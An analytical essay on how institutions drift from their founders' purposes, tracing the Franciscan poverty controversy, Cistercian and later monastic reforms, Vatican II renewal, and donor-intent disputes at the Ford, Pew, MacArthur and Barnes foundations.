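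Earlier that year he had summoned friars from Narbonne and Béziers, two Spiritual strongholds, and he detained 64 at Avignon, where the papal court then was. Michael of Cesena, the new minister general, asked each friar whether he accepted the ruling and, if not, whether he believed the pope had the power to make it. Twenty-five refused to accept the ruling. They went before a Franciscan inquisitor, Michel le Moine, whom Clement had once removed from office for persecuting Spirituals. Four still refused, and the secular authorities burned them at Marseille on 7 May 1318.

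The Community soon lost the pope's support as well. In 1321 an inquisitor at Narbonne arrested a lay associate of the friars for saying that Christ and the apostles had owned nothing. A Franciscan lecturer objected that Nicholas III had taught the same, and the case went to John XXII. He reopened the question Nicholas had decided and consulted more than sixty churchmen and scholars. In December 1322 he gave up the papacy's ownership of most of the goods the friars used, which undid Innocent's arrangement of 1245. On 12 November 1323, in *Cum inter nonnullos*, he declared it heretical to maintain that Christ and the apostles had owned nothing.

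For ninety years the Community had justified its way of life by papal rulings, and it had no good answer when Pope John XXII reversed them. Michael of Cesena, who had questioned the Spirituals about their obedience, broke with John in 1328 and took refuge with the emperor in Munich. The debate was now largely about the limits of papal authority, according to *John XXII and the Michaelists*. Later reformers, notably the Observants and the Capuchins, tried to return to the Rule.

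### Whether the order drifted

The Spirituals argued that Francis had written plainly and had forbidden friars to explain his words away, yet friars had done so within four years of his death. Angelo Clareno, one of the Spirituals' leaders, argued that no one could fully understand the Rule without the Testament, and that the order's poverty had become a legal fiction. Clement V did not side with the Spirituals on doctrine, so his finding that many of the abuses they alleged were real is good evidence for that part of their case.

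The Community could answer that huts might house a dozen men but not several thousand, especially if the Church asks them to preach and teach. They had kept the Rule's ban on ownership, and the Rule also allowed spiritual friends to provide clothes. In it, Francis had promised obedience to the pope and asked for a cardinal to be the order's "governor, protector and corrector". If that promise authorized the later changes, they were not drift, but it seems a stretch to read it as permission for anything a pope might approve, since Francis spent his last days trying to prevent such changes.

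Whether the order drifted therefore depends on the standard used. Judged by Francis's words, its arrangements for money had drifted by 1245 at the latest. The order's early practice supports the same conclusion, since the first friars lived in poor huts and worked with their hands. How Francis would probably have judged the arrangements is harder to establish. Even Gregory and Leo, who had both known him well, drew nearly opposite conclusions.

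Historians disagree about how much choice the friars had. Accrocca calls Gregory's bull an attempt at "dual fidelity", to the founder's text and to the needs of an order that could no longer live as its first members had. On this view, growth forced the change. But he agrees with the historian Giovanni Miccoli that Francis believed an established order could keep fully to his original way of life. In *The Poor and the Perfect* (2012), Neslihan Şenocak gives the friars more of the responsibility, arguing that they came to regard study as part of religious perfection, and increasingly as a way to gain prestige and power. The recruitment rules after 1239 support her argument, because an order that only needed more preachers did not have to turn away laymen.

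Malcolm Lambert and David Burr concentrate on the later stages. Lambert, according to Brunner, treats John's bulls of 1317 to 1323 as one coherent attempt to reform the order and its doctrine. Burr suggests that the leadership resisted Olivi largely because it feared outside critics, who already said that nobody could keep the Rule. Brunner thinks John concentrated on discipline at first because both parties had presented the quarrel to him as a matter of discipline. These explanations are compatible but differ on whether the decisive pressure came from the pope or from the friars' fear for their reputation.

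The Franciscan record is unusually good evidence of how the order's mission drifted. In the papal bulls, "necessary" became "necessary or useful", and a chapter defended the previous interpretation as though it were the original. The record is much weaker evidence of why the mission drifted, because the order grew, recruited clerics, took on papal work and received gifts in the same few decades. The Dominicans grew under many of the same pressures without a comparable crisis over poverty, which suggests that the absolute wording of the Franciscan vow mattered. But the comparison is only partial, because the Dominicans' founder set out to create an order of educated preachers, and university work did not threaten that purpose.

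The Franciscans are a single case, and they are well known because they fought, wrote constantly and survived. Their history alone can't be used to estimate the rate at which religious orders drift from their missions. An estimate would also have to include the smaller orders of friars that the Second Council of Lyon barred from taking new members in 1274.

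## Monastic reforms that returned to the founder's rule

For centuries, friars who thought their order had strayed kept trying to return to Francis's Rule. Monks had long done the same with the Rule of Benedict of Nursia, a sixth-century Italian abbot. These movements are good candidates for a restoring force, and most followed similar steps. Some members compared the founder's surviving text with the life around them, then got permission to live differently, usually in a separate house. If the stricter house attracted recruits, it could found others.

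### Cîteaux and the Charter of Charity

In 1098 Robert, the abbot of Molesme in Burgundy, left with about twenty monks to start a new monastery at Cîteaux. The monks at Molesme had come to live much as other Benedictines did, with long church services, income from parishes, and peasants doing most of the work. Those at Cîteaux wanted to keep Benedict's Rule strictly, including its daily manual labor. Robert returned to Molesme within about a year. Under its third abbot, Stephen Harding, Cîteaux founded La Ferté in May 1113 and Pontigny, Morimond and Clairvaux by 1115, according to the University of Sheffield's history of the Cistercians.

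Harding drafted a constitution, the Charter of Charity, to keep these daughter houses to one way of life. The version in OCSO's *The Charter of Charity*, a translation from the order now known as the Trappists, begins by requiring every house to understand the Rule as Cîteaux does and to introduce no other meaning. It also requires all houses to use the same chant and service books, which made it easier to notice when a house changed something.

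Once a year the abbot of the founding house visited each daughter house. If he found breaches of the Rule, he corrected them with the local abbot's advice. He had little to gain by inventing faults, because he could not give orders about the daughter house's property against the will of its monks, and the founding house could not demand money from it.

All the abbots met once a year at Cîteaux in a general chapter. There they could accuse a colleague of neglecting the Rule, and he had to lie prostrate and accept a penance. An abbot who showed contempt for the Rule received up to four warnings before the case went to the local bishop. If the bishop did nothing, other abbots could remove him, and his monks would elect a replacement.

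A similar procedure applied to Cîteaux. If its abbot strayed, the abbots of La Ferté, Pontigny and Clairvaux warned him up to four times and then complained to the bishop of Chalon. If that failed too, the abbots of the daughter houses could depose him. The Order of Cistercians of the Strict Observance (OCSO) describes this as intervention from below.

According to the University of Sheffield, the Gilbertines and Premonstratensians adopted the annual meeting and the yearly visits. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council required orders without general chapters to start holding them every three years, with Cistercian abbots to advise.

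### Tithes and land

Early Cistercian statutes barred abbeys from taking other people's tithes (the tenth of the harvest that farmers owed to the Church), income from parish churches, rents from villages, or the labor of serfs. Monks were to live from their own land, with the help of lay brothers, men under vows who did much of the farming. In 1132 Pope Innocent II freed the order from paying tithes on what it grew. The exemption helped the monks live by their own work, but local clergy lost income whenever an abbey acquired land.

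The restrictions did not last. In 1147 the order absorbed the monks of Savigny, whose roughly thirty houses already held churches and tithes and largely kept them. Other abbeys began to accept the same kinds of income, and before his death in 1181 Pope Alexander III complained that Cistercians were abandoning their original principles. Around 1190 the general chapter banned further purchases of land, citing the order's reputation for greed, but abbeys kept acquiring it. From 1208 the chapter let them lease out their less useful land, and it later relaxed the conditions. The 1215 council made the order pay tithes on newly acquired land.

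The Charter's inspection system probably failed here because it compared each house with the others. That works when a single abbey departs from common practice, but a visitor whose own abbey collects tithes is unlikely to object to them elsewhere. The Charter also allowed the general chapter to amend the order's observance, so the body responsible for correcting relaxations could also approve them. Visitors also had the least authority over property, where the order changed most.

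The Cistercian order had drifted within a century by the standard of Cîteaux's founders. The case for drift is weaker by Benedict's standard, because his Rule does not mention tithes and assumes that a monastery owns property. Landed wealth mattered under the Rule mainly because it let monks stop working with their hands.

### Reform by separation

Later reformers usually ended up leaving the larger order instead of converting it.

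| Reform | Text the reformers appealed to | Branch they left, which continued |
|---|---|---|
| Cistercians, 1098 | Benedict's Rule | Other Benedictines |
| Franciscan Observants, from 1368 | Francis's Rule | Conventuals |
| Capuchins, 1528 | Francis's Rule and Testament | Observants |
| Discalced Carmelites, 1562 | Carmelite Rule as approved in 1247 | Carmelites of the older observance |
| Trappists, 1664 | Benedict's Rule and early Cistercian practice | Cistercians of the Common Observance |

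The first Observants depended entirely on permission from the order's ministers general and the popes. The minister general Gerard Eudes allowed Giovanni da Valle to follow Francis's Rule literally at Brogliano, a hermitage in central Italy. By Muscat's account, Pope Clement VI extended this permission to four more hermitages, but in 1354 another minister general suspected the hermits of heresy and suppressed the group. Innocent VI revoked its privileges the next year. Paoluccio dei Trinci revived the movement in 1368, and this time it spread.

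Muscat quotes the historian Duncan Nimmo, who thought two developments had helped lead to the reform. Discipline in the order had declined, and friars were making more copies of Francis's writings and of stories about his first companions. The constitutions that Pope Benedict XII gave the order in 1336 did not mention the ban on money, so these older texts gave friars a standard that the newer regulations left out.

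Pope Leo X divided the order in 1517. He gave the Observants, by then the larger branch, the leadership of the Friars Minor, and the Conventuals continued separately. Within ten years some Observants thought their own branch had become too comfortable. In 1525 Matteo da Bascio left his friary to live as a wandering preacher, wearing the kind of habit he believed Francis had worn. Clement VII approved the group that became the Capuchins in 1528. Their constitutions of 1536 adopted the Testament, which Gregory IX had set aside three centuries earlier, as a guide to the Rule. In 1563 the Council of Trent allowed most begging orders to own property, but not the Observants or the Capuchins.

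Teresa of Ávila lived for more than 25 years in a crowded Carmelite convent where richer nuns had private apartments. In 1562 she opened a small house in the same city. The head of her province had withdrawn his support, so she put the house under the local bishop. Friars joined her reform in 1568, and some of the older Carmelites fought it. In 1577 they seized one of the reformed friars, John of the Cross, and imprisoned him in Toledo for about nine months. The reformed, or Discalced (barefoot), Carmelites became a separate order in 1593.

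Armand-Jean de Rancé had held La Trappe, a run-down Cistercian abbey in Normandy, since boyhood as a source of income. In 1664 he became its resident abbot and imposed silence, manual labor and a diet without meat, fish or eggs. The regime attracted recruits, and other houses later adopted it, but the Trappists became a separate order only in 1892. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the General Chapter*, Pope Francis (2022) told the branch they had left that the word "common" in its name distinguishes it from a "special" observance.

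These reforms restored the founder's rule in only part of an order at a time. They gave members who wanted a stricter life a place to live it, and may have left the older houses with fewer people to object. Competition for novices and donors could also have pushed the older branches to improve. The table cannot show how often reform succeeded, because it lists only movements that lasted. For example, the hermits suppressed in 1354 would have been forgotten if nobody had restarted their reform.

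According to an old saying of their admirers, the Carthusians were never reformed because they were never deformed. They did revise their statutes several times, but no large group broke away to restore a stricter life, as groups did among the Franciscans and Carmelites. If the order stayed unusually steady, a founder's text cannot be the main reason, because Bruno of Cologne, who founded it in 1084, wrote no rule. The fifth prior, Guigo, set down its customs in the 1120s. He limited each house to about a dozen monks, who spent most of their time alone in their cells. The order grew slowly, and it had a general chapter by 1141, when there were still only a few houses to supervise.

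### Which founder the reformers returned to

A sceptic could object that the reformers' idea of the founder was their own invention. The Cistercians are open to this charge because they refused to take children, although Benedict's Rule lets parents offer young sons to a monastery. Their farms also depended on lay brothers, who do not appear in the Rule.

The historian Constance Berman argued in *The Cistercian Evolution* (2000) that much of the order's account of its beginnings, including the Charter's papal approval in 1119, dates from the second half of the twelfth century, when abbeys that had grown up separately wanted a common past. Many specialists rejected her dating but agree that the founding documents changed. The University of Sheffield accepts the approval of 1119 but notes that the earliest version of the Charter, from about 1114, is lost and that someone expanded the account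 of the foundation in about 1147. Schindele records that Josef Turk found an older version of the Charter in the university library at Ljubljana in 1939. Until then, readers had known only a later revision.

Teresa had a similar difficulty, because the text she regarded as the original Carmelite Rule was a revision that Innocent IV had approved in 1247, and the Rule's first readers were male hermits on Mount Carmel. In a declaration on Cistercian life, the Trappist General Chapter follows "the first Fathers of our Order" in interpreting Benedict, so Trappists have to be faithful to both Benedict and the early Cistercians.

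Rancé was stricter than Benedict, who forbade only the meat of four-footed animals and hoped to impose "nothing harsh, nothing burdensome". Rancé also thought scholarship unsuitable for monks. The Benedictine historian Jean Mabillon answered him in 1691 with evidence that monks had studied from early times.

Most of these reformers wanted less property, less comfort and less contact with outsiders, even where the founder had been moderate. This suggests that they admired strictness for its own sake and read the founding texts accordingly. Francis presents a further problem because, as Muscat notes, scholars still debate whether he meant to found a religious order at all.

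The reformers' accounts of their founders had some basis in the texts, however. Benedict's Rule does require manual labor and Francis's does forbid money, and many houses had stopped following these rules. Critics of the reformers could read the same texts, which is how Mabillon could answer Rancé. Reformers could choose which parts of a founder's life to stress, but a surviving text made some claims about him hard to defend.

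### The Second Vatican Council

In 1965 the Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops, told all religious orders to reform. Its decree, *Perfectae Caritatis*, combined a "constant return to the sources" with adaptation to modern conditions. It required orders to honor their founders' spirit and special aims, along with their "sound traditions", but ranked the Gospel above any founder. It also required them to drop obsolete rules and change religious dress that was unhealthy or unsuited to their work. The decree warned that renewal depended more on keeping existing rules than on writing new ones.

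Because the decree referred to the founders' *spirit*, orders had to ask what a founder would probably have judged right. Suppose a founder had set up schools for poor girls, and by 1965 her order mostly taught girls whose parents paid fees. Sisters could cite the decree either to justify leaving the schools to work in slums or to justify keeping the schools as a sound tradition.

The Vatican's *Ecclesiae Sanctae* (1966) contained the rules for carrying out the decree. Over the next few years, each order held a special general chapter to revise its constitutions, and many experimented with changes. Membership fell in many countries. In the United States, the number of Catholic sisters dropped from about 180,000 in 1965 to under 50,000 fifty years later.

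In "Catholic Religious Vocations: Decline and Revival" (2000), the sociologists Rodney Stark and Roger Finke attributed the decline in vocations largely to the Second Vatican Council. They argued that it removed many of the rewards of religious life but kept the main sacrifices, such as celibacy. They said monks and nuns lost their special claim to holiness because the council taught that all Christians are equally called to it. They also argued that orders which kept or restored a demanding common life recruited better. In 1996, Helen Rose Ebaugh and colleagues had attributed the fall in the number of sisters mainly to economic development, which gave women other careers.

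The speed of the decline supports Stark and Finke's explanation, because women's opportunities grew more gradually. The number of men in religious orders also fell, which new careers for women cannot explain. On the other hand, orders of sisters grew in much of Africa and Asia under the same decree. The decree applied to every order, so there are no exempt orders to compare with the rest. Stark and Finke's argument is mainly about the council's wider teaching, so even if they are right, the instruction to return to the founders may have done little harm. By 1983 religious superiors were asking for help in assessing the recent past, and the Vatican responded with a statement of basic norms.

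Even if the decree did cause a decline, that would not prove drift. Sisters who left fee-paying schools to work in the slums could have become more faithful to their founder while attracting fewer recruits.

### Abbeys that lasted

Some economists have taken the long lives of monasteries as evidence of good governance. In *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys*, Rost, Inauen and colleagues (2008) counted all 133 abbeys of Benedictine monks that had existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland, and found that they had lasted an average of 604 years. The researchers then excluded the years before 1000, because Benedictine monasticism was not yet distinct. They also disregarded temporary closures and counted an abbey that reopened after a complete closure as a new one. This gave 150 foundations with an average life of 463 years.

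Outside forces, mainly the Reformation and the state seizures of church property around 1803, closed 79 of the 150 monasteries (53%). Internal failure ended another 40, about a quarter. Of these, 20 closed through mismanagement, 11 became another kind of institution, and nine ended through "control failure," which includes hostile takeovers. Six closed voluntarily and 25 still existed.

The count's strength is that it includes the abbeys that disappeared, but it probably understates internal failure. Abbeys that the state closed in 1803 could not later fail from internal causes, and the authors acknowledge that monks' wealth or bad reputation may have encouraged the hostility they classify as external. Their adjustment also dropped 14 early houses, at least four of which had become collegiate churches, whose clergy could own private property.

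Ellwangen shows that an institution can survive without staying faithful to its founder's rule. Founded in 764, it stopped being a monastery in 1460, when it became a collegiate church, and continued in that form until 1802. Rost and colleagues sensibly count the change as a closure. But if the monks had kept Benedict's name while living comfortably on rents, the same method would have counted Ellwangen as a success until 1802. Rost and colleagues write that the Benedictines always returned to Benedict's ideals, but their study does not measure how closely any abbey kept his Rule.

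*How a multiple orientation of control reduces governance failures* (Inauen, Osterloh and colleagues, 2015) came closer to measuring conduct. It used a survey of 106 male religious communities in Austria, Germany and Switzerland about their visitations, the modern form of the inspections in the Charter of Charity. Substantial cases of sexual abuse came to light in 14 of the communities in 2010, and about twenty leaders reported other serious breaches of rules. Misconduct was less common where visitors gave more weight to rules and spiritual life than to finances. The frequency of visits was weakly related to abuse and had no clear relation to abuse and other breaches combined.

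These results are preliminary because the number of cases is small and community leaders themselves described both the inspections and many of the breaches. If the pattern holds, the Charter's instruction to look for violations of the Rule may have mattered more than its requirement to visit every year. Benedictine visitors in the survey came about once every five years.

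## Donor intent at the Ford, Pew, MacArthur and Barnes foundations

American private foundations have no outside inspectors like the visitors who examine monasteries. A foundation's trustees manage an endowment, give away part of the proceeds and usually choose their own successors. They don't answer to customers, voters or members. If they depart from donor intent, the purpose for which the donor gave the money, the outsider with the clearest power to object is the state's attorney general. Critics have accused the trustees of Ford, Pew, MacArthur and Barnes of betraying their donors, but those donors left very different instructions. Albert Barnes fixed the place of every picture on his walls, while John D. MacArthur left no instructions.

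### Ford

Edsel Ford, the son of the carmaker Henry Ford, founded the Ford Foundation in Michigan in 1936 with a gift of $25,000, a year after Congress raised estate taxes. According to EBSCO's *Ford Foundation Is Established*, the family wanted to manage its assets and keep control of the Ford Motor Company. Edsel's charter dedicated the money to "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare", which is broad enough to allow almost any respectable grant.

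Edsel died in 1943 and Henry in 1947, and their bequests made the foundation the largest in the world. Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, became its president. He commissioned a panel under the lawyer Rowan Gaither, which advised the foundation to work internationally for peace, democracy, education and the relief of poverty. He then helped recruit trustees from outside the family, until his vote counted for no more than anyone else's. *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation* (Fleishman, 2018) quotes a 1973 interview in which he said, "We lost control the minute we started to enlarge the Board," and added that he still thought Gaither's report was good.

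The Ford Foundation began with grants in Michigan. In 1953 it moved its headquarters from Detroit to New York, and it later paid for public-interest law firms, which Henry Ford II disliked. He resigned from the board in December 1976. In his letter to the other trustees, he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that many professionals in philanthropy seemed to forget this. He asked the board to consider how to strengthen the system that had produced the foundation. The *New York Times* reported his resignation on its front page a month later.

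His letter was milder than its reputation. He denied being a tycoon who thought everyone in philanthropy was a socialist, and he praised the foundation's "magnificent record of achievement". He also objected, Stars and Stripes (1977) reported, that the foundation was taking on as many problems as it had a decade or more earlier with half the income. Many of the foundation's officers thought that if he felt so strongly, he should have stayed on the board.

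Wooster (2002), in *Nation's Leading Foundations Violate Donor Intent*, lists Ford among the foundations that ignored their founders' ideals. He cites $1 million for campaigners for higher local minimum wages and $500,000 to support affirmative action at the University of Michigan. He also concedes that Ford had retreated from its earlier reliance on an expanding welfare state. Susan Berresford, then Ford's president, said that Henry Ford II's criticism no longer applied and pointed to the foundation's work on home ownership.

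Joel Fleishman, a Duke University professor who favors permanent foundations, argues that the Ford Foundation's trustees cannot have departed from donor intent because no donor ever expressed any in concrete form. He is right that the charter contains none. The founders may well have disapproved anyway, since the elder Henry Ford objected to the very idea of a foundation. But Henry Ford II appointed the panel that set the foundation's purpose, and he took a leading part in choosing its senior officers. If he counts as a founder, as Basil O'Connor might at the polio charity, then a founder authorized much of what he later regretted.

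People now treat his resignation letter almost as a founding text. Conservatives cited a passage from it for decades as a warning about liberal foundations. In 2015 Darren Walker, then Ford's president, cited the same passage to justify a new focus on inequality, arguing that anyone who wanted to strengthen capitalism had to correct its excesses. The historian Benjamin Soskis, whose work the foundation has helped fund, calls this "rhetorical jujitsu" in Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords*. Henry Ford III joined the board in 2019, the first family member to do so since his grandfather left.

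### Pew and MacArthur

J. Howard Pew, an oil executive, was much clearer about what he wanted. He created the J. Howard Pew Freedom Trust in 1957 to acquaint Americans with "the evils of bureaucracy", "the values of a free market" and the need for limited government. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Your Legacy*, a guide from an association of mostly conservative donors, quotes the deed at length. The trust was one of seven family trusts that made up the Pew Charitable Trusts, which for a time supported conservative organizations such as the American Enterprise Institute.

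Pew died in 1971. As the other founders died, professional staff took a larger part in choosing grants. Roger Williams reported in *Foundation News* that by 1991 the trusts had dropped almost all their right-wing grants and were paying for some projects that opposed the business interests the family had valued. According to Wooster, the trusts spent $52 million on environmental programs in 2000. They gave $6 million that year to a group that lobbied for stricter limits on air pollution.

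Rebecca Rimel, Pew's president, said in 2000 that "we cannot divine" what J. Howard Pew would have done in current circumstances. This answer is weak because he had written down his opinion of government controls. She could have pointed out that his Freedom Trust deed applied to only one of the seven trusts. Wooster does not separate the trusts' grants, so we cannot tell from his figures how much of the Freedom Trust's own money went to causes its founder opposed. But that trust should have kept funding free-market education whatever the others did, so the near disappearance of such grants is good evidence of drift.

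MacArthur, who made his fortune in insurance, left his trustees to decide how to spend it. "You people, after I'm dead, will have to learn how to spend it," he told them. *Toward a Deeper Understanding of Donor Intent* (Moody and Peng, 2025) quotes the remark as an example of deliberate vagueness. After he died in 1978, the foundation became best known for the MacArthur Fellowships, which in 2001 paid each winner $500,000 over five years. It also supported human rights groups and environmental causes. Wooster describes MacArthur as a "crusty conservative" whose foundation does not represent his outlook. Jonathan Fanton, then its president, replied that the foundation supported organizations where people of all opinions could talk.

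MacArthur let his trustees choose how to spend his money, so it is difficult to call their choices drift. Critics of those choices have to appeal to his character instead. The judge Robert Bork thought that a donor's life would usually show which uses of his money he would have rejected, even if he left no written instructions. In *Law Outside the Market* (2006), Schramm argued that executives without clear instructions should look to the donor's spirit, but his example was the donor's willingness to take risks. These two tests can conflict. Wooster noted that the fellowships had moved away from political activists towards established academics, and 14 of the 23 fellows in 2001 were college professors. MacArthur might have preferred the academics' politics but still thought that funding them was a timid use of his money.

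### Barnes and the move from Merion

Albert Barnes, a chemist who grew rich from an antiseptic, built a gallery at Merion, outside Philadelphia, for his Renoirs, Cézannes and Matisses. He hung them in his own arrangements and used them to teach people how to look at art. In 1922 he gave the foundation the purpose of promoting "the advancement of education and the appreciation of the fine arts". Its bylaws, quoted in Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Importance of Place* (2006), called for "plain people" who worked in shops, factories and schools to have free access to the gallery after his death.

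Barnes gave the collection under an agreement called an indenture, in which he ordered that after his death none of the pictures ever be "loaned, sold or otherwise disposed of". ArtsJournal's *Albert Barnes Shaken* (2023) reprints the clause, which excepted only pictures that had decayed until they were worthless. Barnes also barred anyone on the faculty or board of the University of Pennsylvania from becoming a trustee.

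Barnes died in a car accident in 1951. His associate Violette de Mazia kept teaching his method until shortly before she died in 1988, and control then passed to trustees who had not worked with him. Lincoln University, a historically Black institution, filled most of the board seats under Barnes's plan. Richard Glanton, who became the foundation's president in 1990, got court permission for a single tour of about 80 paintings to pay for repairs. The tour raised at least $15 million, but the courts reserved what was left for renovating the gallery. The foundation spent at least $5.9 million on legal fights with the local zoning board, and by 1998 it had used up its endowment.

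In 2002 the Barnes trustees asked the Montgomery County Orphans' Court, which supervises charitable trusts, to let them enlarge the board from five to 15 and move the gallery to central Philadelphia. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004) reported that three local foundations, including Pew, had promised to help raise $150 million if the collection moved.

American courts have two main ways to change the terms of a charitable trust. Under **cy pres**, a court can replace a purpose that has become illegal, impossible or impracticable with a similar one. Under **deviation**, it keeps the purpose and changes an administrative term that now obstructs it. In the Barnes case, people could still study art, so Judge Stanley Ott treated the board's size and the gallery's location as administrative matters and applied deviation. The trustees would have needed cy pres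 if Barnes had left money to treat a disease that doctors later eradicated.

That classification is open to dispute. A defender of the ruling points out in *The Real Meaning of a Court Battle*, published in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, that Ott began by quoting the educational purpose in the charter. Opponents could reply that the gallery at Merion was how Barnes taught, so moving it changed the education he had in mind. When a judge describes a donor's purpose more generally, more of the donor's instructions become details that a court can change under the doctrine of deviation.

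A court should depart from a donor's terms no further than the problem requires, so Ott considered smaller remedies before allowing the move. In January 2004 he approved the larger board but told the trustees to appraise the art not on display and Barnes's country house, Ker-Feal. Museums generally consider it unethical to sell art to pay running costs, but Ott wrote that this objection might "have to yield to the donor's expressed wishes", according to Super Lawyers' *Keeping Matisse in the Hood*. In December he ruled that sales would raise only $20 million, too little to keep the foundation solvent, and that moving was "the least drastic modification".

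Students at the foundation disagreed, and their lawyers argued that higher admission prices and the sale of assets, including a Courbet that was not part of Barnes's displays, would erase the deficit (Los Angeles Times, 2004). Nicholas Tinari, of the group Barnes Watch, had said that the foundation could live on its income if it returned to its 1990 level of spending. The $150 million also depended on the move, so donors who wanted the collection in the city helped make staying in Merion look impossible. Zaller, in *The Barnes Foundation rulings (Part 2)*, suggests that Ott simply gave way to a coalition of political, commercial and philanthropic interests.

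### Who may object

Hardly anyone could challenge Ott's decision, because a person who sues needs standing, a legal interest of their own in the outcome. The attorney general represents the public's interest in a charity, and neighbors and admirers usually have no standing. Donors' relatives sometimes have more success. The Robertson family sued Princeton University over a gift made forty years earlier to train students for public service, and the university eventually returned millions of dollars.

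At the Barnes, the attorney general's office seemed to side with the trustees. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Judge Ott rebuked a deputy attorney general in 2003 for apparently "cheerleading" for the foundation's plans. The students took part only as friends of the court, outsiders whom a judge allows to present arguments, and their lawyers were unsure whether they could appeal.

Montgomery County and the Friends of the Barnes later asked Ott to hear new proposals for funding the gallery in Merion. The Los Angeles Times' *Barnes gets go-ahead to move art* (2008) reported that he ruled in 2008 that the Friends had no "actual interest" in the matter. The county had not criticized the attorney general's performance because it felt it could not properly attack another government body, which ArtsJournal (2008) called a "Catch 22". Opponents tried again after a 2009 documentary, *The Art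 of the Steal*, which they said contained new evidence, but Ott refused to reopen the case. He also ordered the Friends and a lawyer who had filed his own challenge to pay $40,000 of the foundation's legal fees, according to Sullivan's *Barnes Relocation Case Sanctions Award Upheld, But Also Reduced*.

The attorney general therefore cannot be relied on to return a foundation to its donor's intent. Schramm cites legal scholars who find that attorneys general mostly leave charities alone unless they see dishonesty or extreme imprudence. The Barnes trustees had to go to court only because they wanted to break specific terms of the foundation's indenture. Trustees in Pew's position can change direction one grant at a time without a judge's approval. Barnes's detailed indenture forced the trustees to defend the move in public but did not prevent it.

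The new gallery opened on 19 May 2012, with the pictures hung in Barnes's arrangements in rooms that copy the old ones. In 2023 another judge allowed the foundation to lend up to 20 paintings at a time. Judged by Barnes's words, the move and the loans are drift. The move may serve his educational purpose better, since many more people can visit than in Merion, where the zoning board once limited attendance to 500 a week. Barnes would almost certainly have objected. The gallery is a short walk from the Philadelphia Museum of Art, which he called a "house of artistic and intellectual prostitution".

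### What famous disputes leave out

Wooster published his charges through the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that monitors foundations. He wanted to show that liberal foundations were spending conservative fortunes, though his article reports several grants that do not fit that thesis. His aim gave him no reason to look for a liberal donor whose foundation moved to the right, or for a conservative foundation whose trustees followed their donor's wishes. Fleishman has the opposite interest and says that many of the largest and most admired foundations show no such departures, but neither writer counted how many foundations departed from their donors' intent.

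The four foundations cannot show how often missions drift either. People know about them because they were rich and because someone complained, and Moody and Peng observe that donor intent usually gets close attention only in such "extreme cases". Most of the tens of thousands of other foundations in the United States have no staff, so professional employees, whom critics blame at Pew, could not have changed them. Even among the four, the number that drifted depends on whether Henry Ford II counts as a founder and how much MacArthur delegated. A survey of 424 family foundations is better evidence of how often missions change, because it did not select them for their disputes.

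### The dead hand

Some critics think a donor's wishes should not bind later generations at all. They call a dead owner's continuing control over property the "dead hand", and argue that people who can see current needs should decide how to meet them. Heather Higgins collected examples in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?* Victorian trustees could give the poor only green clothes because the donor's name was Greene. Benjamin Franklin left money for loans to married apprentices, a group that gradually disappeared. A St. Louis fund for travelers heading west outlived its purpose, and changing it took seven court cases and more than thirty years.

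Starr Murphy, John D. Rockefeller's lawyer, concluded that "the wisdom of living men will always exceed" that of the long dead. Some old purposes are harmful, such as the whites-only scholarships that Moody and Peng mention. Moody and Peng also describe a democratic version of the argument, that rich donors already have too much influence while alive and should not keep it for centuries.

Defenders of donor intent reply that living trustees have their own interests. Higgins notes that foundation employees want their peers to think well of them, since those peers may offer them their next job. She argues that if every board follows current opinion, foundations will all support the same causes and neglect unfashionable ones. Schramm adds that the endowment is the donor's money, not the staff's. Defenders also commonly argue that donors who expect betrayal will give less. That is plausible,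 but Higgins offers it as a hypothesis, and the Roundtable's guide supports it with opinion and no figures.

The case against binding trustees to a dead donor's instructions is strong when the donor prescribed a method that no longer works, and courts can already change the terms in such cases under the doctrines of cy pres or deviation. The case is weaker when the donor's purpose can still be carried out. A trustee could fund free-market education as easily in 1991 as in 1957. To justify stopping, the trustee would have to argue either that the cause no longer needed the money or that the donor was wrong, which would mean claiming the right to overrule him.

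Moody and Peng describe the Philanthropy Roundtable as the main defender of donor intent and the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy as the main advocate of giving communities more say. In 2023 Walker, the Roundtable's president and four other leaders jointly defended donors' freedom to pursue their own causes. Critics answered that the intentions of rich, mostly white people should not decide where the money goes.

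Moody and Peng reviewed two decades of writing on donor intent and concluded that both sides treat it too simply. A donor may have wishes about the cause, the place, the board, the investments or the date the foundation closes, and may be strict about one and relaxed about another. For example, a donor could require a foundation to protect whales in the Pacific forever but leave the methods to marine biologists.

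### Closing dates, yearly readings and a return to the donor

Higgins accepts much of the argument against the dead hand but still wants trustees to obey donors, so she proposes limiting the lives of most foundations. With a closing date, trustees who knew the donor can spend the money before strangers replace them, which leaves fewer handoffs at which the purpose can change. Moody and Peng find support for the idea both among people who fear that permanent foundations will betray their donors and among people who fear that they will obey those donors for too long.

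Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at Sears, Roebuck and helped build nearly 5,000 schools for Black children in the South, required his fund to close within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948, nine years early. He objected to permanent endowments mainly because he thought their trustees become more anxious to preserve money than to use it. John Olin, a chemicals and munitions manufacturer, worried more about betrayal. Henry Ford II's resignation convinced him that strangers would take over his foundation too, so he told his trustees to spend its assets within their working lifetimes. It stopped making grants in 2005. More recently, the Atlantic Philanthropies closed in 2020, and Bill Gates announced in 2025 that his foundation would spend its money and close by the end of 2045.

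A closing date does not protect against early drift. Rosenwald's limit would not have stopped the Ford family from giving up control, which it began to do within about fifteen years of the 1936 charter. Fleishman also fears that if new donors all avoid permanence, the country will lose institutions that can work on a problem for generations. Michael Joyce, who debated Higgins in the Roundtable's volume, shared her concern for donor intent but thought legal, cultural and political pressure could keep permanent foundations faithful to it.

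James Buchanan Duke, a tobacco and electricity magnate, tried to protect a permanent endowment in 1924. He confined it to North and South Carolina and to four kinds of beneficiary: hospitals, orphans, rural Methodist churches and four named colleges. He set the percentage each would receive, and he paid the trustees to attend to their duties. He allowed them to redirect money to similar purposes in the two states. He also explained why he had chosen each cause, saying, for example, that orphans were least able to help themselves. The trustees read the whole trust indenture aloud once a year.

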